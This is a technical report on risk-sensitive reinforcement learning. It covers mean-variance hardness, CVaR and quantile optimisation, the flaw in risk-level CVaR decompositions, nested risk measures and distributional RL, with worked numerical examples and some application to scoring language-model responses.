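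This puzzle is hard only when its numbers are large. When rewards are small integers, we can add the total reward so far to the state and approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in reasonable time, using linear programs over the mean and the second moment. For agents that cannot see their past rewards, the problem is NP-hard even with small numbers, so remembering past rewards makes the problem easier to solve as well as improving the result. Piribauer and colleagues study the penalized objective in games with nonnegative rewards and no fixed length. Deciding whether its best value reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP.

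### Refusing a free point

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also remark that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may then seek losses, because a lower total is closer to the mean. Piribauer and colleagues proved a version of this for nonnegative rewards. Once the accumulated reward passes a computable threshold, every optimal policy must minimize its expected further reward.

In their example, an agent arrives at a state holding n points with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and can then take one more point without giving anything up. With c = 1, the rule "take the point if you hold fewer than k" performs as follows for different values of k.

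| Takes the free point when holding | Mean | Variance | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 1.75 | 1.19 | **0.56** |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| Any number | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Under the best of these rules, the agent turns down a free point once it has two. The objective is E[R − c(R − μ)²], where μ is the mean of R. For a small change in the policy, we can treat μ as fixed, so each outcome contributes R − c(R − μ)², a parabola that peaks at R = μ + 1/(2c) and falls beyond it. Here the peak is at 2.25, so going from 2 points to 3 lowers the objective. Exponential utility has no peak, so the entropic objective never penalizes a free point.

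Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, call this a conceptual flaw and test some replacements. The semi-variance, which counts only outcomes below the mean, has the same flaw. Raising a good outcome also raises the mean, which leaves the bad outcomes further below it, and squaring can make the added penalty arbitrarily large. The mean absolute deviation, E|R − μ|, works if its weight is at most 1/2. Raising a good outcome increases this deviation by at most twice the increase in the mean, so the objective cannot fall. The bound of 1/2 is tight. Penalizing shortfalls below a fixed threshold also works and, unlike the absolute deviation, does not require randomized policies.

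### What algorithms achieve despite the hardness

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use the same parabola to bring back step-by-step solutions. The variance is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all numbers y, and the minimum is at the mean. The best penalized value is therefore

max over y of { max over policies of E[R − c(R − y)²] }

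With y fixed, the inner problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for an agent that keeps track of y minus its rewards so far. The algorithm guesses y, solves the inner problem backward from the last step, and replaces y with the resulting policy's mean total reward. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes, and no round lowers the objective.

The algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, because the best value as a function of y can have several peaks. Xia and Yu prove that it finds the global optimum when rewards and transitions are linear in the state and action and the state and action spaces are convex. In multi-period portfolio selection, which meets these conditions, the algorithm reached the known solution from every starting guess they tried. In a ten-period inventory problem, it always found the global optimum when the initial stock was between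 0 and 4 units, but some guesses led to slightly worse local optima when it was between 5 and 10. These findings are consistent with the hardness results, since the number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Other work changes the problem. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023), also by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, treats the whole probability distribution over states as the state, so that a Bellman equation holds. Xia and Yu consider this intractable to compute in general. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), by Xia and Ma, finds global optima, but for the long-run variance of the per-step reward rather than the variance of the total. For example, a machine that alternates between earning 0 and 1 has a per-step variance of 0.25, but its total is almost perfectly predictable.

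### One response and one score

A model that writes one response has no later step in which to react to early luck, and the hardness proof, which needs a long series of choices, no longer applies. If there is no KL penalty and the top-scoring response to a prompt has a fixed score, that response is the best choice under any variance penalty or limit, because it has the highest mean and no variance. Nobody can list every response with its score to find the best one, but that is equally true when maximizing the plain average.

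If scores are noisy, the randomizing example carries over unchanged because it has only one step. The best policy under a variance limit may then be a mixture of responses, but it never needs more than two, so one could find it by checking pairs. With noisy scores, the variance penalty can also favor a worse response, as the parabola did. With c = 1, a response that always scores 1 beats one that scores 1 or 9 with equal chance, although the second never scores lower.

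Penalizing the variance across prompts brings back something like loss-seeking, even with fixed scores. Suppose two prompts are equally common, the best possible score is 1 on the hard one and 10 on the easy one, and every score up to those limits is available. If the model scores 1 on the hard prompt and x on the easy one, the objective at c = 1 is (1 + x)/2 − (x − 1)²/4. This is largest at x = 2, so the optimal model scores only 2 on the easy prompt even though it could score 10. Penalizing only the variance within each prompt avoids this.

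A within-prompt penalty can still misdirect training, even though it leaves the best response unchanged. If scores are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the objective is p − c p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − c(1 − 2p). At c = 2, the slope is negative whenever p is below 0.25. A model that starts with a 10% success rate would therefore learn to fail every time, because always failing also has zero variance. Recovery would be slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that when the reward varies little on a prompt, the gradient of the ordinary objective is small.

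Rewarding variance, as a risk-seeking objective does, changes the optimum itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that with two actions worth 0 and 1, the variance is largest when the agent picks each half of the time. Adding the mean pulls the optimum toward success, but not all the way. With a bonus of 2 times the variance (λ = 4), the objective is

p + 2p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p²

The slope is 3 − 4p, so the best success rate is 0.75. At that rate the objective is 1.125, compared with 1 for a model that always succeeds. For any bonus weight b above 1, the best rate is 1/2 + 1/(2b), and for smaller weights it is 1. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If a success scores 10 instead of 1, any weight above 0.1 makes some failure optimal.

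Making a mediocre response that scores 0.5 available does not change the optimum. The mean there is 0.75, and a response scoring x contributes x + 2(x − 0.75)². This contribution is 1.125 for a score of 0 or 1 and 0.625 for a score of 0.5, so the optimal policy still gives the worst response a quarter of the time. The entropic objective at the same λ has no such optimum, since its value rises from 0.93 at a success rate of 0.75 to 1 when the model always succeeds.

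## Can CVaR and quantiles be optimized one step at a time?

CVaR and quantiles can both be optimized one step at a time if the agent tracks one extra number along with the state. For CVaR, that number can be the reward still needed to reach a fixed threshold. For quantiles, it can be a risk level that changes from step to step. Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that using a changing risk level for CVaR can select the wrong policy, after researchers had built on that method for eight years.

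### A plan that changes halfway

Suppose a fair coin flip pays 7 on tails. On heads, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a second fair flip that pays 3 or 10. The agent wants to maximize CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average payoff over the worst half of outcomes.

| Plan for heads | Possible returns | CVaR before the first flip | CVaR after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 4 (1/2), 7 (1/2) | 4 | **4** |
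| Flip again | 3 (1/4), 7 (1/2), 10 (1/4) | **5** | 3 |

Before the first flip, the agent should plan to flip again, because that plan has a CVaR of 5, the average of the 3s and half of the 7s that make up its worst half of outcomes. After heads, a return of 7 is no longer possible and the worst half is just the 3, so the sure 4 looks better. An agent that solves the problem again then abandons its plan, and if it always does so, its CVaR measured before the first flip is only 4.

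This time inconsistency is why ordinary backward induction fails. We would first choose what to do after heads, pick the sure 4, and never find the plan worth 5.

### Tracking the reward so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to turn CVaR into an ordinary problem with a larger state ("average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR). The threshold formula for CVaR makes this possible. The best CVaR over all policies is

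max over policies of max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − R, 0)] }

The order of the two maximizations doesn't affect the result, so we can fix z first and look for the policy with the smallest average shortfall below z. Xia and Yu's method for variance has the same structure but uses a parabola instead of the shortfall.

For a fixed z, let y be z minus the reward earned so far, and let W(s, y) be the smallest achievable average shortfall from state s. At the end of the episode W = max(y, 0), and before that, without discounting,

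W(s, y) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, y − r(s, a))

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for a cost, with y as part of the state. The last step is to choose the z that maximizes z − W(s₀, z)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. With a discount factor γ, the next y becomes (y − r)/γ and the right side is multiplied by γ.

In the coin game, the best threshold is z = 7. After heads, the sure 4 falls short of z by 3, while a second flip falls short by either 4 or 0, an average of 2. The agent therefore flips again. It keeps to its original plan because, once z is fixed, the objective is an ordinary average.

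A local search can miss the best z because the objective can have flat stretches and several peaks. In this game, the objective is 4 for every z between 4 and 5, then rises to 5 at z = 7, so a local search that starts at 4.5 could stop there.

The larger drawback is the size of the new state space. The number y can take any value, and a sensible grid for it depends on the scale of the rewards and the length of the problem. Researchers therefore looked for an extra variable with a fixed range.

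### Carrying a risk level

CVaR can also be written as the lowest average return an opponent can force by changing the probabilities of outcomes. The opponent may multiply each probability by up to 1/α, as long as they still sum to 1, so its best strategy is to move all the probability onto the worst α fraction of outcomes.

We can split this reweighting into steps. Suppose the next state is s with probability p_s, and let ζ_s be the share of the worst α fraction that passes through s. Then

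CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s CVaR_{α_s}(R | s), where α_s = α ζ_s / p_s

The shares sum to 1. The new level α_s is the fraction of outcomes from s that belong to the overall tail, so it cannot exceed 1. Under the plan of flipping again, half of the tail passes through heads and half through tails, so the level stays at 0.5 on both sides. The formula then gives ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5, which is correct.

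Hau and colleagues credit this formula to Pflug and Pichler and give a new proof that it is exact for a fixed policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), by Chow, Tamar and colleagues, used the formula to search for the best policy. The algorithm stores a value for each state and risk level, and picks the best action for the current state and level. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels suits every problem. A single table of these values was also supposed to give the best policy for every starting level. Other researchers adopted the method widely, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

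### A maximum and a minimum in the wrong order

The error arises when the algorithm goes from evaluating a policy to choosing one. The best CVaR is a maximum over policies of a minimum over ζ, so the opponent chooses ζ after seeing the policy. The algorithm instead picks the best action separately for each risk level, which amounts to computing a minimum over ζ of a maximum over actions. This lets the agent act after seeing ζ, which can only help it. The two values agree in some problems, but Hau and colleagues give a small example where they differ.

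A fair coin flip leads to state 1 or state 2, and α = 0.5. In state 1, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. State 2 always pays 10. Let ζ be the share of the tail that passes through state 1. ζ is also the risk level in state 1, because α and the probability of state 1 are both 0.5. The formula inside the minimum has the following values.

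| ζ | Gamble | Sure 0 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | **−14** | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | **0** | 40 |

The smallest number in each column is in bold. The gamble has a CVaR of −14 and the sure payment a CVaR of 0, so the best possible value is 0. The algorithm takes the minimum of the last column and returns 4, which no policy achieves. To get 4, the agent would have to take the sure payment when ζ is low and the gamble when ζ is high. But ζ exists only in the calculation, and the agent must commit to one action in state 1.

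A finer grid of risk levels does not close the gap. The table already includes ζ = 0.6, where the exact minimum lies, so the equation causes the gap, not rounding. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because the formula does work for evaluating a policy.

In this example the reported value is wrong, but the two actions tie at ζ = 0.6, so the algorithm might still choose correctly. A second example from Hau and colleagues removes that possibility. Again a fair coin flip leads to one of two states, and state 2 now pays 200. State 1 offers three actions, and the following payoffs reproduce all of the published values:

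- **Bold:** −600 with probability 1/4, otherwise 600.
- **Safe:** 0 for sure.
- **Middle:** −100 or 400 with equal chance.

At α = 0.5, the middle action is best, with a CVaR of 50. The algorithm never chooses it, because at each risk level in state 1 either the safe or the bold action looks better. The values of those two actions cross at level 0.5, where the algorithm reports a value of 100, but the true CVaR is 0 whichever of them it takes. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

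### Inconsistent risk levels

Why does the table report 100 for a policy worth 0? Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to the way the policy itself depends on the risk level. They call the reported value minus the true CVaR the evaluation gap, and prove that it is never negative. It is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every possible episode so that three conditions hold together:

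1. The level starts at α, and at the end of an episode it equals α times the factor by which the true worst case multiplies that episode's probability.
2. The average of the next levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, equals the current level.
3. At each point, the policy's action for the assigned level is the action it actually took.

In the second example, the algorithm's policy takes the bold action in state 1 when the level is above 0.5 and the safe action otherwise. The calculation keeps the level at 0.5 in both states, so the agent takes the safe action and the algorithm reports a value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100. But the worst half of episodes is then the half that passes through state 1 and returns 0. The correct level in state 1 is therefore 1, but at level 1 the policy takes the bold action, so no level satisfies all three conditions.

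A policy that ignores the risk level automatically satisfies the third condition, which is why evaluation works for fixed policies. Some policies that use the level also have no gap. For example, one that takes the middle action at levels of 0.5 and above, and the safe action below, gets the correct value of 50. The algorithm doesn't choose it because the flawed policy appears to have a value of 100.

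Godbout and Durand also use the same problem to show that a single policy can't always be optimal for every starting level. The CVaR of each action depends on the starting level as follows.

| Starting α | Bold | Safe | Middle | Correct level in state 1 for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −200 | **0** | −100 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | **50** | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | **133** | 67 | 100 | 0.5 |

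All three starting levels lead to level 0.5 in state 1, but each requires a different action there. A deterministic policy that sees only the state and the current level can take only one of these actions, so it must be wrong for at least two of the starting levels, however good the training algorithm is. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, which is relevant to proposals for a single language model with an adjustable α.

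They describe reward tracking as limited to one starting level as well, but that limit applies only to the choice of z. The Bellman equation for W does not contain α, so a complete table of W works for every α. In this problem, the best thresholds for the three starting levels are 0, 200 and 600. In state 1, the action with the smallest average shortfall is the safe one when 0 is still needed, the middle one when 200 is needed, and the bold one when 600 is needed. The reward still needed therefore separates three situations that the risk level does not distinguish. An algorithm that learns W only around one threshold does not get this benefit.

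Risk levels still have the practical advantage of a bounded range, and it is still unknown how common the evaluation gap is. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a gap-free version based on risk levels.

### Why quantiles are different

For a quantile, the changing risk level does work. The quantile at level α is at least z exactly when the chance of a return below z is at most α. We can treat α as a budget of allowed failures and divide it among the next states. If state s receives the share ζ_s, then up to a fraction α_s = α ζ_s / p_s of its outcomes may fall below z. The quantile of the whole is the best result over all divisions:

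quantile_α(R) = max over ζ of { min over s of quantile_{α_s}(R | s) }

For CVaR the opponent chooses ζ, but for a quantile the agent does, so the maxima over policies and over ζ can be taken in either order. The remaining minimum over states doesn't prevent optimizing one step at a time, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Hau and colleagues prove that the resulting equations find the best quantile for problems of any finite length, and that the best policy need not randomize.

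In the earlier problem with payoffs of −50, 0, 10 and 100, the agent should gamble in state 1 if it is maximizing the quantile at α = 0.3, although it should not under CVaR at α = 0.5. If it gambles, 20% of all episodes end at −50, which is less than 30%, and the rest end at 10 or more, so the quantile is 10. If it takes the sure 0, half of all episodes end at 0, so the quantile is 0. The quantile ignores the size of the loss, which makes the problem easier to split into steps but also makes the quantile a poor guard against disasters.

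A quantile is not always unique. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal chance, every number from 0 to 1 is a valid median. Hau and colleagues found that the equations in an earlier quantile method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau give the highest valid quantile, not the lowest as claimed. For a model that answers correctly exactly half of the time, the lowest valid median score is 0 and the highest is 1.

Exchanging two maxima also helps with entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a more cautious relative of CVaR. In this report's notation,

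EVaR_α(R) = max over λ < 0 of { (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] − log(1/α)/|λ| }

Ni and Lai proposed a risk-level method for EVaR, but Hau and colleagues show that it is wrong even for a fixed policy. For a return of 0 or 1 with equal chance and α = 0.75, the method gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. However, for each fixed λ, the EVaR formula contains only the entropic objective, which one can optimize step by step without any extra state. One then only needs to search over λ.

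### Nested risk

Another way to restore consistency is to change the objective. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) applies a risk measure again at every step, where the ordinary Bellman equation takes an average. With CVaR and no discounting, this gives

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V(s′)) }

The paper derives such equations for finite-horizon problems and for discounted infinite-horizon problems. It also proves that a form of policy iteration converges in the infinite-horizon case. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the approach to unbounded costs and a wide class of risk measures. It shows that an optimal policy needs only the current state and doesn't have to track thresholds or risk levels.

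In the coin game, the nested objective at α = 0.5 values the second flip at 3 and the sure 4 at 4, so the agent takes the 4 and never has reason to change that plan. But the plan's static CVaR is 4, while flipping again would have given a static CVaR of 5. The nested objective is consistent because, unlike static CVaR, it evaluates the worst half of what can happen next at every step.

Applying CVaR at every step can produce extreme caution. Suppose an agent flips ten fair coins, earns 1 for each head, and uses the CVaR that averages the worst half of outcomes. The worst half of each flip is a tail, so the nested CVaR of the total is 0, as if all ten flips were certain to be tails, which has a probability of only about 0.1%. The static CVaR of the same total is 3.77. If every sampled token of a long response counted as a random step, this caution would compound over hundreds of steps.

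However, *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) points out that nested CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a fair coin flip leads either to a sure 2 or to a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the gamble averages 2, so both branches are worth 2 and the nested CVaR is 2. The static CVaR is −0.4, because the worst half of all outcomes combines the −10s with 2s, while the worst half of the gamble combines them with 10s.

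Iancu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two objectives with an example. Two moves each go up with the same unknown probability, either 0.4 or 0.6, and the cost is 100 if the moves differ and 0 otherwise. The risk measure is the higher of the average costs under the two probabilities. Before the first move, the chance that the moves differ is 0.48 under either probability, so the measure is 48 and taking this gamble is better than a sure cost of 50. After the first move, whichever way it went, the higher average is 60, so the sure cost is better. A nested measure gives 60 from the start.

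In the static calculation, the opponent picks one probability for the whole episode, while in the nested calculation it can pick again after seeing the first move. Bäuerle and Glauner prove more generally that, for coherent risk measures (a class that includes CVaR), an agent with a nested objective behaves as if an opponent chose new transition probabilities from a permitted set at each step. That may be the right model when the probabilities are uncertain and can change over time, but a poor one when the user just wants few bad episodes.

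Iancu and colleagues cite a theorem that any time-consistent measure of the total return must be a composition of one-step measures, which rules out most alternatives to nesting. Exponential utility without discounting meets this requirement and is still easy to interpret, because nesting it gives the same value as applying it once to the total return. Nested CVaR has no such direct interpretation, and users must choose a measure for every step without an obvious way to match it to the static risk they care about.

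Some compositions still bound the static CVaR. For rewards, applying CVaR at one stage and the mean at the other never gives less than the static CVaR. Taking the worst case at the last stage and CVaR before it never gives more, so it is a safe estimate. In the example with a static CVaR of −0.4, the safe estimate is −10. Taking the worst case at the first stage and CVaR afterwards gives 2, which is not safe because it exceeds the static CVaR.

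## What did learning the whole return distribution add?

Learning the whole return distribution produced much better game-playing agents and a simple way to make them cautious or bold, but it did not extend the range of continuous objectives that step-by-step methods can optimize. This approach, distributional reinforcement learning, stores a probability distribution of the return for each action in each state, where ordinary methods store only an average. One can compute a CVaR or a quantile directly from this distribution, but to optimize either one over the whole return, the agent still needs to track its past rewards or a changing risk level.

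### A Bellman equation for distributions

Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy afterwards. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the equation

Z(s, a) ~ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

where "~" means that both sides have the same distribution, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the random next state and action. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads with equal chance to a state that always returns 4 or to a state that returns 0 or 10 with equal chance. Without discounting, Z is 5 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 11 with probability 1/4 each. The ordinary Bellman equation would keep only the average, 5.5.

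For a fixed policy, repeated updates with this equation converge to the true return distributions, just as updates with the ordinary equation converge to the true expected returns. Bellemare and colleagues show this using the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average difference between two distributions' quantiles. Each update shrinks the largest distance between the estimated and true distributions by at least the factor γ.

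When the agent also improves its policy, the predicted average returns still converge, but the predicted distributions may not. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance, so the second is better by 0.01 on average. An agent that underestimates both of the second action's outcomes by 0.02 switches to the first. Its prediction for the previous state then changes from equal chances of roughly 1 and −1 to a guaranteed 0, which increases the error from 0.02 to 1. If the two actions have exactly the same average reward, the updates can alternate between the two distributions forever.

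### Storing the distribution

The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical methods store an approximation. C51, the categorical method of Bellemare and colleagues, uses 51 fixed values evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and a neural network learns the probability of each. Discounting these values and adding the reward usually moves them off the grid, so the algorithm splits each value's probability between the two nearest grid points. On a grid of 0, 1 and 2, a return of 1.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. This keeps the mean at 1.3 but adds a variance of 0.21. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) shows on a small chain of states that the method overestimates the variance over many updates.

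Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and let the values move. Their method stores N values, each with probability 1/N, and value number i estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). Nobody has to choose a range of returns in advance. With step size ε, the update for each stored value θᵢ is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε ( τᵢ − 1[r + γz′ < θᵢ] )

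Here z′ is one of the next state's stored values, and the bracket is 1 if the target r + γz′ falls below the current estimate and 0 otherwise. (The paper's description of the loss function swaps the weights for over- and underestimates, but its formula is right.)

Suppose N = 2, so the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. The current state's estimates are 4 and 6. The reward is 1, there is no discounting, and the next state's stored values are 2 and 6, so the targets are 3 and 7. With ε = 0.1, averaging over both targets gives the following update.

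| Level | Old estimate | Change from target 3 | Change from target 7 | Average change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.075 | +0.025 | −0.025 | 3.975 |
| 0.75 | 6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.025 | 6.025 |

If the agent always moves to the same next state, the two estimates drift apart until they hover around 3 and 7. In general, an estimate stops drifting when the fraction of targets below it equals its level. Each update depends only on whether the target is above or below the estimate, so a target of 7 million would have moved both estimates as far as the 7 did.

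This robustness means the agent can miss rare disasters. The experiments used 200 stored values, so the lowest level is 0.25%. A disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes can therefore be missing from all 200 values and from the average the agent computes from them.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) then removed the fixed levels in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by training a network that takes any level τ as an input and outputs the quantile at that level. The table compares the agents with DQN, a Q-learning agent that stores only averages, on 57 Atari games. Scores are percentages of a human player's score.

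| Agent | What it stores for each action | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The average return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | Probabilities of 51 fixed values | 701% | 178% |
| Quantile regression | 200 movable values | 915% | 211% |
| Implicit quantile network | A function from levels to quantiles | 1019% | 218% |

All four agents chose actions by the average return, so none of the improvement comes from seeking or avoiding risk. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that predicting a distribution gives the network more to learn from and makes its targets more stable, but they did not test these explanations.

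### Choosing actions with a distorted mean

An implicit quantile network also makes it easy to add a risk attitude. Averaging its outputs over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean. Passing each level through an increasing function h first gives a distorted mean:

Q_h(s, a) = E[ quantile of Z(s, a) at level h(τ) ], with τ uniform between 0 and 1

For CVaR, h(τ) = ατ, so the agent draws its levels from between 0 and α. The Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing, is h(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A negative η shifts weight toward bad outcomes and a positive η toward good ones.

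Suppose an agent chooses between a certain return of 4 and a gamble whose return is 0 or 10 with equal chance. The two options have these values under each rule.

| Rule | Sure 4 | 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | **5** |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | **4** | 0 |
| Wang, η = −1.5 | **4** | 0.67 |
| Wang, η = +1.5 | 4 | **9.33** |

The rule can be changed without changing the network or its loss function. The change does affect what the network learns, because the target r + γz′ depends on the action the agent would choose next. A cautious agent therefore learns the returns of its own cautious behavior.

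Dabney and colleagues tried several distortions on six Atari games and measured the ordinary average score. Both risk-averse rules scored much higher than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, although the more cautious of the two, CVaR at 0.1, scored somewhat lower than the neutral rule on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking rule scored significantly lower than the neutral one on three of the six games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which earns points in many games, but they leave the question open.

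These scores don't show whether the agents maximized the CVaR of a whole episode. At each state, the rule uses only the return from there onward. An agent following it would take the sure 4 in the coin game, even though flipping again gives a better static CVaR.

### Statistics that one can compute recursively

An agent may need to store only some statistics of the return distribution. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if an agent can always compute their values in a state exactly from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics in the next states. The mean is Bellman closed on its own, as are the mean and variance together and the first K moments for any K.

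A state's median return cannot be computed from the medians of its possible next states alone. Suppose that with probability 0.4 the next state is one that always returns 0, and otherwise it is one whose median return is 3. If that second state always returns 3, then 60% of all returns are 3 and the overall median is 3. If it instead returns 3 only 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, its own median is still 3, but only 36% of all returns are 3, so the overall median is 0.

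Rowland and colleagues prove that, with discounting, a finite set of averages of functions of the return is Bellman closed only if it carries the same information as the first few moments. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) explain in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, without discounting, the averages of xˡ exp(λx) for l = 0, 1, …, L, where x is the return, also form a Bellman closed set. The case L = 0 is exponential utility. The statistics stored by the categorical and quantile methods are not Bellman closed, so both methods are approximate even with perfect knowledge of the transitions.

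Treating stored statistics as possible returns can make the error much worse. Expectiles generalize the mean in the way that quantiles generalize the median. For a return of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the expectiles at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An algorithm that treats these numbers as three equally likely returns cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.04 in one step and cuts it again in the next. In experiments by Rowland and colleagues, the estimates collapsed to a single value. They fixed this by constructing a distribution whose expectiles match the stored ones, then applying the Bellman equation to that distribution.

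They also prove that the average error of the categorical and quantile methods shrinks to zero as one stores more statistics. These guarantees are weak for practical numbers of statistics. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, but the error bound for 200 quantiles is 302. The learned distributions are often accurate anyway.

### Why only two kinds of objective survive

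Marthe and colleagues then asked which objectives an algorithm could optimize if it could store the exact return distribution of every state. They studied problems of finite length without discounting. Their idealized algorithm works backward from the last step and, in each state, picks the action whose return distribution has the best value under the chosen objective.

They proved that the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives for which this algorithm always finds the best policy, apart from objectives that rank distributions the same way as one of these two. "Continuous" means that a small change in the distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, changes the objective only slightly. The ordinary and exponential Bellman equations already optimize these two objectives with one number per state, so learning the full distribution adds nothing for them.

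Any objective that the algorithm can optimize must have two properties:

- **Independence:** if one distribution is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse the order.
- **Translation:** adding the same constant to every return in both distributions must not reverse the order either.

Independence matters because the algorithm chooses an action in one state without considering the other states the agent could have reached by chance. The algorithm also ignores what the agent has already earned, which is why translation matters.

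CVaR fails the independence test. The table shows the sure 4 and the earlier gamble, each mixed half and half with a sure 100.

| Option | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR after mixing with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | **4** | 4 |
| 0 or 10 | 0 | **5** |

If a coin flip either pays 100 or leads to this choice, the algorithm picks the sure 4 and gets a CVaR of 4. The gamble would have given a CVaR of 5, because the worst half of outcomes excludes the 100 and contains only the gamble's 0s and 10s, which average 5. Backward induction made the same mistake in the earlier coin game. CVaR does pass the translation test.

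Square-root utility, by contrast, satisfies independence, as any expected utility does, but fails the translation test because it makes an agent more willing to take risks as its winnings grow.

The proof starts from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a continuous objective with the independence property must rank distributions by an average utility E[f(R)]. The translation property then requires a gamble and its certainty equivalent to stay equally good when both rise by the same amount. This is the delta property, which only linear and exponential utilities have.

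Quantiles are not continuous in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they fail independence too. The state that returned 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0 has a median of 3, which is better than a sure 2. When each is mixed with the 40% chance of a 0, their medians become 0 and 2, so the ranking reverses. Hau and colleagues' step-by-step method for quantiles avoids this problem because its agent also tracks a risk level.

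Tracking past rewards also avoids it. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a "stock" to the state, the reward so far plus a starting amount the designer can choose. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR uses the same idea. With the stock, distributional methods can optimize CVaR, a risk-seeking version of it, and objectives such as keeping the return near a target. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various requested scores. Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that, with the stock in the state, distributional methods can optimize some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot. Storing distributions can therefore widen the choice of objectives after all, but only together with the larger state.

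### Errors over a 70-step chain

Even when the agent's policy is fixed, approximation errors accumulate. Marthe and colleagues bound them for the quantile method. Each rounding to N values moves a distribution by at most its range divided by 2N. If each reward lies in a range of length Δ and there are H steps, returns have a range of at most HΔ, and H roundings can add up to H²Δ/(2N). A risk measure can magnify this error by a constant L, so

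error in the risk measure ≤ L H² Δ / (2N)

For CVaR, L = 1/α, because averaging over only the worst α fraction of outcomes can magnify an error in the tail by that factor. For exponential utility, L can grow exponentially with the range of returns.

They tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, with N = 1000. The exact distribution is easy to compute because the total reward can only be a whole number from 0 to 70. The bound on the Wasserstein distance, 2.45 at 70 steps, was about twice the measured distance. For CVaR at 0.1 and 0.25, the error grew with the square of the chain's length, as predicted, but they divided the bound by five to compare its curve with the measured error.

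The unscaled error bound for CVaR at 0.1 is 24.5, nearly as large as the true value of about 28. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require storing 245,000 quantiles.

### One response, one score

Most of this machinery is unnecessary when a model writes one response and receives one score. There is no next state, so the distributional Bellman equation reduces to Z = R. Scoring a group of responses to the same prompt samples the score distribution directly, with no accumulated rounding error.

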